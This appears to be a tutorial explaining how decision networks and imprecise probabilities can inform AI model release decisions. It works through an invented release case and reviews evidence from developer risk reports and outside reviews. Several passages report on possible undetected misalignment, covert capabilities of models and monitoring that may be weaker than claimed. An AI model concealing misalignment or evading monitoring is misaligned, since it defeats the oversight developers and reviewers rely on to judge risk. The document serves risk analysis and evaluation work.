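# Decision networks for AI release decisions when the probabilities of harm are imprecise or disputed

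## What a release decision is and why its probabilities are disputed

A decision network is a diagram of a choice under uncertainty. Many textbooks call it an influence diagram. It shows the available options, the uncertain events that affect the outcome, and the value of each outcome. The diagram is backed by tables of probabilities and values, which an analyst can use to compute the best option. Decision analysts developed the method in the mid-1970s, and medicine is one of the fields that use it most.

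A developer that has finished training an AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. Regulators and auditors face versions of the same choice. The usual calculation needs a single number for the probability of serious harm. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, informed people either disagree about that number or offer one with little basis. The theory of imprecise probability lets an analyst replace the single numbers with ranges and check which conclusions still hold.

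### Who decides, and between which options

In the United States in 2026, the developer makes the initial decision to release a model or withhold it. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Several people or bodies within a company may hold a veto. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they include the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts these vetoes among the most important parts of the company's safety policy, but he regards the policy as a plan because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

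Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that requirements for outside audits were still taking shape late that year through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress. Auditors' access still depended on what each company allowed.

Four options cover most of the range, and they differ in how much the developer can undo.

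| Option | Who can run the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated agents | Access, at any time, but not what the model has already done |
| Trusted access | Selected outside partners | Access, partner by partner, but not what partners have learned or built |
| Public interface | Anyone with an account, through the developer's servers | Access and features, for everyone at once, but not harm already done |
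| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the numbers that make up the trained model | Almost nothing: copies stay in circulation, and users can strip out safeguards |

Internal use is at the cautious end of the table, but it still carries risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, treats irreversible threats from internal use as a separate category. For some forms of misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend), it rates catastrophic harm from external use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. This matters when an analyst defines "hold", because the internal risk remains if staff keep using the model. The analyst can leave that risk out of the comparison only if it is the same under every option.

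Anthropic moved through these options in stages with its Mythos models. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company first had models of this class in February 2026 and gave them only to a limited set of partners until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were in place. *Claude Mythos*, also by thezvi, explains that the model could find unknown security holes in essentially all major software, so Anthropic gave it to security firms so they could patch those holes first. Amodei adds that the company probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by waiting, and the analysis has to include such losses from delay.

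Restrictions can also apply to what the model will do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An option in a release decision therefore combines an audience with a set of safeguards. The release case, an invented example that later sections work through in full, has just three options: full release, restricted release and hold.

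### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, all things considered. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Take a developer with only two options, release or hold. Suppose a release that causes no serious harm is worth 10, a release that causes serious harm is worth −90, and holding is worth 0. Write *h* for the probability that a release causes serious harm. Then

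EU(release) = 10 × (1 − *h*) − 90 × *h* = 10 − 100*h*, and EU(hold) = 0.

If *h* is 0.04, releasing has an expected utility of 6 and the developer should release. If *h* is 0.15, releasing has an expected utility of −5 and the developer should hold. The two options have equal expected utility at 0.10, so the better choice depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.10.

The standard justification for averaging in this way, set out in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010), rests on three conditions on a person's preferences. Completeness requires that the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that no option is so good or so bad that even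 the smallest chance of it outweighs every other consideration. Anyone whose preferences meet all three conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility under one probability distribution. Completeness is the doubtful condition here, because it requires the developer to rank the options even with almost no idea what *h* is.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an international safety guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An expected utility also includes the benefits of release.

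### The parts of a decision network

With one uncertain event, a line of algebra is enough. Real release decisions involve several events that depend on one another, and a network keeps track of the dependence. It has three main kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, lists the options.
- A chance node, drawn as an oval, stands for an uncertain event and lists its possible states.
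- A value node, usually a diamond, holds the utilities.

Arrows, called arcs, join the nodes, and no path of arcs may lead back to the node where it started. An arc into a chance node means that the event's probabilities may depend on the node where the arc starts. An arc into a value node means that the utility depends on the starting node. An arc into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the starting node's outcome before choosing.

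Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and then decides whether to release the model. "Dangerous capability" is a chance node with an arc to a second chance node, "test result". An information arc runs from "test result" to the decision. No arc runs from "dangerous capability" to the decision, because the developer sees only the test result. A third chance node, "serious harm", receives arcs from the capability and the decision, and the value node receives arcs from the harm and the decision.

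Each chance node has a probability table with one row for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. If there are three release options and the capability is either present or absent, the table for "serious harm" has six rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each. Leaving out an arc from "test result" to "serious harm" means assuming that, once the capability and the release option are fixed, the test result does not change the probability of harm.

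The older way to draw such a problem is a decision tree. A tree also has decision, chance and value nodes, but it draws every possible history as a separate branch, with events in the order they happen and a utility at the tip. One decision with three options followed by ten yes-or-no events gives 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 tips, while a network needs twelve nodes. A tree shows the sequence plainly and can easily represent events that occur only under some options. But it does not show which events are independent of each other, and parties who dispute the probabilities often need to see that.

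### A known chance, thin evidence and disagreement

People say "we don't know the probability" about quite different situations.

Expected utility is designed for decisions in which the outcome is uncertain but its probability is well known. For example, if a safety filter has handled ten million requests and wrongly passed 2 in every 1,000, an analyst can enter 0.002 in the probability table, as long as future requests resemble past ones.

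Thin evidence is a separate problem. If testers try 20 attacks on a new filter and it blocks them all, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 14%. After 3,000 blocked attacks, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. An optimist might enter the same low figure in the table in both cases, and the table would not show how much testing supported it.

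A dispute over Mythos 5.2 was of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that double the pace of its AI research, and the company judged that its internal use of the model did not reach it. thezvi objected, citing an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model, the estimate was 2 or more. Because the interval includes 2, this evidence does not settle whether the model met the threshold. The day after the model's release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

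Disagreement is a third situation, and it can persist even when each expert is quite sure. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The magazine also reports that most people in the AI safety community, which is small and whose premises are contested, think such extreme risks are a few years away. A single expert's estimate can also change substantially. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anyone who had used the earlier figure in a decision network would have had to redo the whole calculation.

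These situations need different remedies. More testing helps when evidence is thin, but it may do little to resolve a disagreement about how to interpret tests, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI that could settle one. Some disputes come from unequal access to the data, and disclosure could narrow those. Averaging the estimates hides these differences. If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, their average of 15.5% looks the same in the table as a measured frequency of 15.5%.

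### Credal sets

An analyst can keep every probability distribution that fits the evidence and judgements accepted so far, called a credal set, instead of averaging. For one yes-or-no event, the credal set is a range, such as "*h* lies between 0.04 and 0.15". For several events, it is a set of joint distributions, which may have to meet conditions that link the events, such as harm being at least as likely with the dangerous capability as without it.

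The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s, and at length in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), that a rational person with weak evidence may hold a set of probability distributions without having to pick one. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general mathematical theory of this idea in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

Each distribution in the set gives an option its own expected utility. The smallest of these values is the option's lower expected utility and the largest is its upper expected utility. With *K* for the credal set and *a* for an option:

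lower EU(*a*) = min over *P* in *K* of EU_P(*a*), and upper EU(*a*) = max over *P* in *K* of EU_P(*a*).

In the two-option example, with *h* anywhere from 0.04 to 0.15, releasing has a lower expected utility of −5 and an upper expected utility of 6. Both are 0 for holding. Kikuti and colleagues count one option as better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. By that standard neither releasing nor holding is better, so the two are incomparable. Giving up completeness means allowing such pairs. The choice between them then depends on a decision rule, and there are several competing rules.

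Comparing options only by their two bounds can hide the fact that one is always better. Suppose the developer could also release a month later, which would make every outcome 1 unit worse and have no effect on *h*. The late release ranges from −6 to 5 and the prompt release from −5 to 6. These ranges overlap almost entirely, yet the prompt release is better by exactly 1 at every value of *h*, because the low end of one range and the high end of the other belong to different values of *h*.

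Kikuti and colleagues also assume that the utilities are fixed. Disagreement about how bad a given harm would be is a separate problem, which a wider credal set does not represent.

### A shared verdict with different probabilities

Anthropic's August 2026 report and an outside review of it are a good test of whether a verdict is enough. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic bases that rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

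METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of this part in October. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

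Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

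Some invented figures show why the reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is dangerously misaligned, is capable of doing the damage, and gets past the safeguards.

| Probability that | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| the model is dangerously misaligned | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| it is capable of catastrophic harm, if misaligned | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| the safeguards fail, if it is misaligned and capable | 0.10 | 0.50 |
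| all three hold | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| all three hold for a later model, with capability at 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The developer and the reviewer both put the risk from the current model at 0.001, and both agree that this is low. For a more capable model, the developer's estimate stays at 0.001 but the reviewer's rises to 0.05. A credal set built from their two distributions therefore gives a single number for the current model and a range from 0.001 to 0.05 for the next one. An analyst who recorded only their agreement that the current risk is low would not see this disagreement coming.

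Capability is also the factor most likely to change. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert capabilities than before and that its own claims about unknown misalignment were somewhat weaker, but held that it had more support for its conclusions than it needed. That assurance should carry less weight with a reader who shares METR's reasons for thinking the risk low. METR's other review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much wider access to company data. In it, METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

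## Drawing the decision network and solving it with single numbers

An analyst first needs a network that gives one answer for one set of numbers. The disputed ranges go into the same network later, to show how a dispute like the one between Anthropic and METR affects a release decision. Building the network takes six steps: list the options, define the events, draw the arcs, fill in the probability tables, set the values and solve. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, warn that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, and much less into computation.

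### Options and events

Full release means that anyone with an account can use the model through the developer's servers. Under restricted release, only selected partners can. Under hold, nobody outside the company has access. Staff use the model in the same way under all three options, so the risk from internal use doesn't affect the comparison.

The two uncertain events, "dangerous capability" and "serious harm", are not yet defined precisely enough. In a chapter of Howard and Matheson's collection, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein recommend the clairvoyant test. The analyst imagines a person who knows the future and checks whether that person could say what happened without asking for clarification. "Serious harm" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much harm, and by when.

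The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In the release case, harm means a single incident that exceeds either threshold within two years after the decision.

It also counts only harm that the release adds. Because no one can directly observe whether an incident would have happened anyway, the analyst estimates the probability of any incident of that size under each option and subtracts the probability under hold. The release case therefore has a zero for hold.

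Capabilities need equally careful definitions. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for cyberattacks that depends on whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They fix the testing setup, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Without a fixed budget, the clairvoyant could not say whether a model meets the threshold, because success rates keep rising with the budget, so a model that fails ten times out of ten may succeed with a larger one. The release case does not specify the kind of capability, because the arithmetic is the same for every kind.

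### Arcs and tables

The arcs are the same as in the earlier testing example, except that there is no test node. Arcs run from the capability and the decision to "serious harm", and from the harm and the decision to the value node.

The missing arcs matter more, because each one is an assumption. Adding an arc into a chance node makes no new claim, as Howard and Matheson point out, but an extra arc into a decision node claims that the decision maker will know more. The release case leaves out three arcs:

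- No arc runs from the decision to the capability, so releasing the model does not change what it can do. This would be doubtful for open weights, which users can train further.
- No arc runs from the capability to the decision, so the developer has to choose without knowing whether the capability is present.
- No arc runs from the capability to the value node, so the benefits are the same with or without it. A real analysis might drop this assumption. The skill at finding security holes that made Anthropic's Mythos model dangerous also made it useful to security firms.

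The capability node needs one number, *p*, the probability that the capability is present. The table for "serious harm" has six rows but needs only two more numbers.

| Dangerous capability | Option | Probability of serious harm | At baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Full release | *q* | 0.15 |
| Present | Restricted release | *q* × *s* | 0.0225 |
| Present | Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |

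The exposure factor *s* is the probability of harm under restricted release divided by the probability under full release. Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplier for expected harm. They set it to 1 for a public interface, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. They say their evidence is weakest on how well access restrictions work. By their central estimates, which they call illustrative, keeping the added harm from a model with serious cyber capabilities below $1 billion a year would require restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The release case assumes much weaker restrictions, with *s* at 15%.

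An analyst could split *q* into smaller steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that misuse leads to harm. The release case combines the last two in *q*. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with test results, but experts must spell out particular routes to harm and will miss some. They may also picture different routes, in which case the combined estimate describes no coherent scenario.

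These are the baseline values, and the ranges that stand for thin evidence and disagreement:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability of the dangerous capability | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| *q*, probability of serious harm under full release, given the capability | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| *s*, exposure factor | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.40 |

### Values and the solution

Full release brings benefits of 100, restricted release 60 and hold 0. Serious harm subtracts 5,000 whichever option is chosen. The unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

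To solve the network, the analyst first averages over "serious harm" for each option and each state of the capability. If the capability is present, full release is worth 100 − 5,000 × 0.15 = −650, and restricted release is worth 60 − 5,000 × 0.0225 = −52.5. The analyst then averages each option's values over the two states of the capability, with weights of 0.08 and 0.92, and picks the option with the largest result.

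| Option | Capability present | Capability absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −650 | 100 | 40 |
| Restricted release | −52.5 | 60 | **51** |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In symbols:

EU(full) = 100 − 5,000*pq*

EU(restricted) = 60 − 5,000*pqs*

EU(hold) = 0

Restricted release has the highest expected utility, 11 more than full release, even though it is not the best option in either state. A developer who knew that the capability was present would withhold the model, and one who knew that it was absent would release it in full. Restricted release is best here because the developer does not know which is true. Compared with full release, it yields 40 less if the capability is absent but avoids most of the loss if it is present.

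### Variable elimination and the oil-drilling problem

These three moves are a small example of variable elimination, a general method for solving decision networks by removing one node at a time. To remove a chance node, the analyst combines all the tables that include it and sums over its states, weighting by probability. To remove a decision node, the analyst takes the maximum over its options and records which option achieved it. Each removal leaves a smaller table, and the last leaves a single number, the expected utility of the best strategy. The textbook section *9.2 One-Off Decisions* adds a preliminary step of deleting every node with no path to the value node.

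With several decisions, the order of removal runs backwards in time. Write D₁ to Dₙ for the decisions in order, I₀ for the events the decision maker observes before D₁, I₁ for those observed between D₁ and D₂, and so on, up to Iₙ for the events still unobserved at the last decision. The best achievable expected utility is

Σ over I₀, max over D₁, Σ over I₁, …, max over Dₙ, Σ over Iₙ of (product of the probabilities) × (sum of the utilities),

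and the analyst works from the right-hand end to the left. The method assumes that the decisions come in a fixed order and that the decision maker remembers earlier choices and observations.

The order matters because swapping the sum and the maximum can change the result. If an analyst of the release case took the maximum in each state of the capability and then averaged, the result would be 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 100 = 92 instead of 51. That would be the right answer for a developer who learns about the capability before choosing, but the developer in this case has to choose without knowing.

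Cabañas, Antonucci and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Interval-Valued Influence Diagrams*, work through a classic example with two decisions. An oil prospector must decide whether to drill at a site that is empty with probability 0.5, wet with probability 0.3 or soaking with probability 0.2. Drilling returns −70, 50 or 200 respectively, and not drilling returns 0. Before deciding, the prospector can pay 10 for a seismic test, which shows one of three patterns:

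| Pattern | If empty | If wet | If soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Open | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Diffuse | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The prospector never sees the oil before drilling, so the oil node goes first. With the test, the probability of a closed pattern is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24. The expected return from drilling after a closed pattern is (−70 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.09 + 200 × 0.10) / 0.24 = 87.5. The other two patterns work the same way. Next comes the drilling decision, with a maximum for each pattern:

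| Pattern | Probability | Expected return from drilling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.24 | 87.5 | Drill |
| Open | 0.35 | 32.9 | Drill |
| Diffuse | 0.41 | −30.5 | Do not drill |

Averaging over the patterns gives 0.24 × 87.5 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.41 × 0 = 32.5, or 22.5 after paying for the test. Without the test, drilling is worth −35 + 15 + 40 = 20. The last maximum is therefore 22.5, and the best strategy is to test and then drill unless the pattern is diffuse. A developer who can test a model before releasing it faces a problem with the same structure, once the network has a test node.

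Listing every strategy would also find the answer, but the list soon becomes too long. An example in *12.3 Sequential Decisions* has only two yes-or-no decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call the fire department, but it has 1,024 strategies. The work in variable elimination depends mainly on the size of the largest table it creates. If there are *n* nodes with at most *d* states each, and the largest table includes *w* nodes, the work grows no faster than *n* × *d*ʷ.

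Arc reversal is an older alternative. Experts find it natural to say how often each seismic pattern appears over each kind of site, which gives an arc from oil to pattern. But the prospector needs the probability of oil given the pattern. Reversing the arc computes this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After a closed pattern, the probability that the site is empty falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.21, and the probability that it is soaking rises from 0.2 to about 0.42.

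In a reversal, each of the two nodes also gains arcs from the other's parents. Here the oil node gains an arc from the decision to test. *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (2013) explains that the analyst can reverse an arc only if no other directed path leads from its first node to its second, because otherwise the new arc would create a cycle. After the reversal, the oil node points only to the value node, so the analyst can sum it out. Cabañas and colleagues report that variable elimination has never needed more work than arc reversal in experiments. The release case needs no reversal because the developer observes nothing before choosing.

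### Modelling errors that change the answer

A network with a mistake in its structure or values still produces a number, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. Small changes to the release case can make any of the three options rank first.

| Version of the release case | Full | Restricted | Hold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 40 | 51 | 0 | Restricted |
| Restricted release missing from the list | 40 | – | 0 | Full |
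| Half of the harm would happen anyway | 70 | 55.5 | 0 | Full |
| Benefits left out | −60 | −9 | 0 | Hold |
| Safeguards counted twice | 76 | 56.4 | 0 | Full |
| Serious harm costs 3,000 | 64 | 54.6 | 0 | Full |
| Serious harm costs 50,000 | −500 | −30 | 0 | Hold |

If the developer leaves out restricted release and compares only full release with hold, it will choose full release, although restricted release would be worth 11 more. The omission can also make the developer too cautious. With *p* at 0.20, full release is worth −50, so the developer would choose hold, while restricted release would be worth 37.5. Anterola and colleagues likewise find that the same model can be unacceptable on a public interface and potentially acceptable with strong access controls. An analyst who asks only whether "the model" is safe enough to release will miss this difference.

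**No baseline for harm.** Suppose attackers could still cause half of the expected harm with a rival's model if the developer held its own back. An analyst who enters the full 0.012 (*p* × *q*) for full release and zero for hold counts harm that the release does not add. With the correct figure of 0.006, full release is best. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a release with existing tools for this reason, and notes that most current evaluations do not do so systematically. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI and then add the model's effect, but they point out that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

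Developers can abuse the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use inconsistent baselines, and warn of a "boiling frog" effect when the baselines shift. If ten successive releases each add a 0.5% chance of disaster compared with the tools already available, each one looks minor, but together they add nearly 5%. A developer deciding on one release can properly use the risk that release adds, but a regulator responsible for all ten also needs the total.

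If the network leaves out benefits, hold is the best option at every positive value of *p*, *q* and *s*, and no evidence of low risk can change that. The harm formula of Anterola and colleagues has no term for benefits, which suits their purpose of setting thresholds for closer scrutiny. They say that the calculation does not determine release decisions. A developer who used it to choose between options would need to add the benefits, or at least a limit on acceptable harm.

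**An analyst can count the same cause twice.** Suppose the experts who gave *q* as 0.15 had already allowed for the model's safeguards. An analyst then adds a node for "safeguards fail", with probability 0.4, and multiplies by it. The probability of harm drops by more than half for no reason, and full release now ranks above restricted release. Murray and colleagues avoid nodes that repeat a way of failing from an earlier step. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein suggest having experts state the assumptions behind their estimates during the interview, so that the analyst can put those assumptions into the model explicitly.

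Double counting can also bias the result against release. An analyst who enters the same cyberattack under both "misuse" and "economic damage" counts its harm twice, which lowers the value of full release to −20, below that of hold.

The loss of 5,000 assigned to serious harm includes a moral judgement about how to weigh the benefits of release against harm to people who may get none of them. With the other inputs at baseline, full release is best if this loss is below about 3,900, restricted release is best between that and about 33,300, and hold is best above that. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the release because they would enter different losses.

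Analysts often put a dollar value on deaths based on the payments people accept for small risks to their own lives. In another chapter of the same collection, Ronald Howard imagines someone offered $1,000 to take a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. Their answer helps set a value they can use in their own decisions about small risks. Howard argues that only that person, or an agent they appoint, may ethically use such a value, and that nobody may impose a large risk of death on others without their consent. A developer who values strangers' deaths this way assumes they consent without asking them.

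Howard's alternative is a ceiling on the risk that one party may impose on another. In a decision network, a ceiling removes options before the calculation starts. In the release case, the probability of serious harm is 0.012 under full release and 0.0018 under restricted release. A ceiling of 0.005 would rule out full release however large its benefits, and a ceiling of 0.001 would rule out both. Setting the ceiling is still a moral judgement, but other people can see it and argue with it.

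A single loss figure can also hide irreversible harm. Suppose 99 in 100 serious incidents cause a loss of 2,000, and one in 100 causes a loss of 302,000 because it kills very many people or does irreversible damage. The average loss is still 5,000, but about 60% of it comes from the rarest incidents. An analyst can show this by splitting "serious harm" into two states with separate probabilities and losses. At these figures the split does not change the expected utilities, but it lets people say if they would accept the first kind of loss and not the second.

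## Turning evidence and disagreement into probability ranges

The release case gives each of its three probabilities a range, and in a real analysis the analyst has to justify both ends of each one. Test results can justify some ranges directly, because testers can count how often a safeguard fails. For an input like *q*, the analyst has to rely on partial beliefs and expert judgement, because there is no way to count how often one particular release causes serious harm.

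### Ranges from test counts

Suppose testers see *x* failures in *n* independent trials, all with the same unknown failure rate. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, covers the rates that fit this count reasonably well. At the 95% level, its ends *L* and *U* satisfy

P(*x* or more failures, if the rate is *L*) = 0.025, and P(*x* or fewer failures, if the rate is *U*) = 0.025.

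For example, suppose security testers try 20 ways of gaining unauthorized access to a model under restricted release, and 3 work. If harm is proportional to the share of misuse attempts that get through, the exposure factor *s* is about 3/20, or 0.15, which is the baseline in the release case. The exact interval runs from 0.03 to 0.38. Real attackers have more time than testers, so an analyst might raise both ends slightly, to the release case's range of 0.05 to 0.40.

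If there are no failures, *L* is 0 and *U* solves (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.025. An analyst who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% at that end and solve (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it is about 0.003.

Peter Walley's imprecise beta model starts from a set of prior beliefs. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown rate, and it has the same effect as adding *k* imaginary trials to the real ones. If a fraction *t* of the imaginary trials failed, the probability that the next real trial fails is (*x* + *kt*)/(*n* + *k*). Walley's model keeps every value of *t* between 0 and 1, so this probability ranges from

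*x*/(*n* + *k*) to (*x* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*).

Before any testing the range is 0 to 1, and it narrows as trials accumulate. The analyst has to choose *k*. A larger *k* gives a wider range, and Walley favoured values between 1 and 2.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | 95% upper bound only | Imprecise beta, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 | 0 to 0.168 | 0.139 | 0 to 0.091 |
| 3 failures in 20 | 0.032 to 0.379 | 0.344 | 0.136 to 0.227 |
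| 0 failures in 1,000 | 0 to 0.0037 | 0.0030 | 0 to 0.0020 |

The imprecise beta ranges are narrower than the exact interval because each is a range for the probability that the next trial fails, which averages over the possible failure rates. The exact interval covers the rates themselves, including fairly unlikely ones.

Unlike the exact interval, the imprecise beta range comes from a credal set. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above it, a run with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is different from the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

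Suppose 99 of every 100 filters have a failure rate of 0.005, and the other one never fails. A filter with a failure rate of 0.005 has a probability of 0.0067 of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, a filter that has done so still has a 40% chance of having that failure rate, although 0.005 lies outside the exact interval. An analyst who used the interval as a credal set would be treating 0.005 as impossible, when the test result is only unlikely at that rate. Using the interval this way is a further judgement, which the analyst should defend with what is known about similar systems.

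### What a non-significant trial leaves open

A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a difference, though many readers assume it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows how large a difference can remain possible after such a finding. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to work through a set of biology laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off.

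In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI help cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

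Because so few people finished, the study also fitted a model that pooled results across all the tasks. It gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. This analysis was chosen after the fact, which weakens it. Even so, a range from about 0.7 to 2.6 is a much better input to a decision network than a ratio of 1, which an analyst would enter after reading only that the main result was not significant.

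That range applies to beginners using models from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suitably estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The upper end should be higher for a model released in late 2026, but the trial gives no basis for saying how much higher.

### Ranges from partial beliefs

An assessor often has some evidence besides the test, such as experience with similar systems, but too little to justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits to a few statements and then finds the worst prior that fits them all. Bishop and colleagues published an early version in 2011. Most of the early work dealt with conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems, for which assessors expect to see no failures.

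Zhao and colleagues extended the method to driverless cars. Their assessor states two beliefs about the unknown failure rate. It is at or below a target *ε* with probability *θ*, and it cannot be lower than some physical minimum. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after testing, that the rate is no higher than a looser bound *b*.

Their theorem says that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates, *θ* on one at or below the target and 1 − *θ* on one above it. If *n* trials produce no failures, those two rates are *ε* itself and a rate just above *b*. The lowest confidence compatible with the signed statements is then

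*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Under this prior, the good case is as bad as the statements allow, and the bad case is the one that testing is least likely to expose.

As an example, *b* can be set to the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and *ε* to a rate 100 times lower. Under the three-over-*n* bound, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone can claim, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. For the formula to give 95%, the ratio (1 − *ε*)ⁿ/(1 − *b*)ⁿ must equal 19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars met the target (*θ* = 0.9) needs a ratio of 19/9, which takes 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10% sure (*θ* = 0.1) needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million.

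So the assessor's signed statement can affect the result more than the test driving does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify separately. A frontier model as a whole is much harder to verify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have no complete blueprint of such a model's internal logic. Testing cannot justify a bound stricter than *ε*, however long it goes on, because the assessor has made no claim about rates below *ε*.

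A more cautious assessment also requires more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors who want to show that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks without failing. The first starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and needs 4,602 successes in a row. The second commits only to the probabilities that this uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and needs 46,861.

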